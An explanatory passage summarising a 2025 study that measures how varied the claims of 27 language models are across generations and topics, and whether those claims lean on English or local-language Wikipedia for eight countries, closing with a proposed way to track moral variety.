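Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found in *What and Whose Knowledge?* that newer models produced more varied text than older ones. If repeated training were already making models much narrower, newer models should produce less varied text. The researchers tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics. Of these, 30 were general, such as nuclear weapons, and 125 concerned historical events and important figures from 12 countries.

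For each topic, the researchers used 200 prompts, such as requests for an essay. Software split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. The researchers then reduced the samples so that each covered about the same proportion of what the model would generate, because a varied model's rare claims appear only in larger samples. From these reduced samples, they calculated the effective number of claims.

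The variety of claims rose over the three years in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest average of any model, with an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for up to 40 web pages from a Google search. Larger models produced less variety than smaller ones. Variety increased when models were given search results, though Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if generated text comes to dominate those results.

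These findings are good evidence against a general decline in variety so far. They don't show that training on model-written text is harmless, because developers also changed their data and methods between versions. Without the model-written text, variety might have risen faster.

To find out whose knowledge the claims represented, the researchers also compared the models' claims for eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local-language articles significantly more for none. Yet topics from non-Western countries did not generally produce less varied claims. When the models answered without search results, most countries had similar variety scores, and Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil scored higher than the rest. A model's claims about a country can therefore be varied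 and still come mostly from what people have written in English.

The third row of the worked example has the same pattern, with plenty of variety in total but too little from Society B. The comparison is limited because claims about historical events are not moral views, and Wikipedia is only a rough guide to what people in a country know. The prompts were in English, which probably favoured English sources. Wright and colleagues combined the models when they compared English and local knowledge, so their results don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

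Researchers could estimate how repeated training affects moral variety by asking each new generation of models moral questions in several languages and comparing the answers with views collected from people in each society. They would need to report each society's share of the views separately from total variety, because total variety can rise while a society's share falls.
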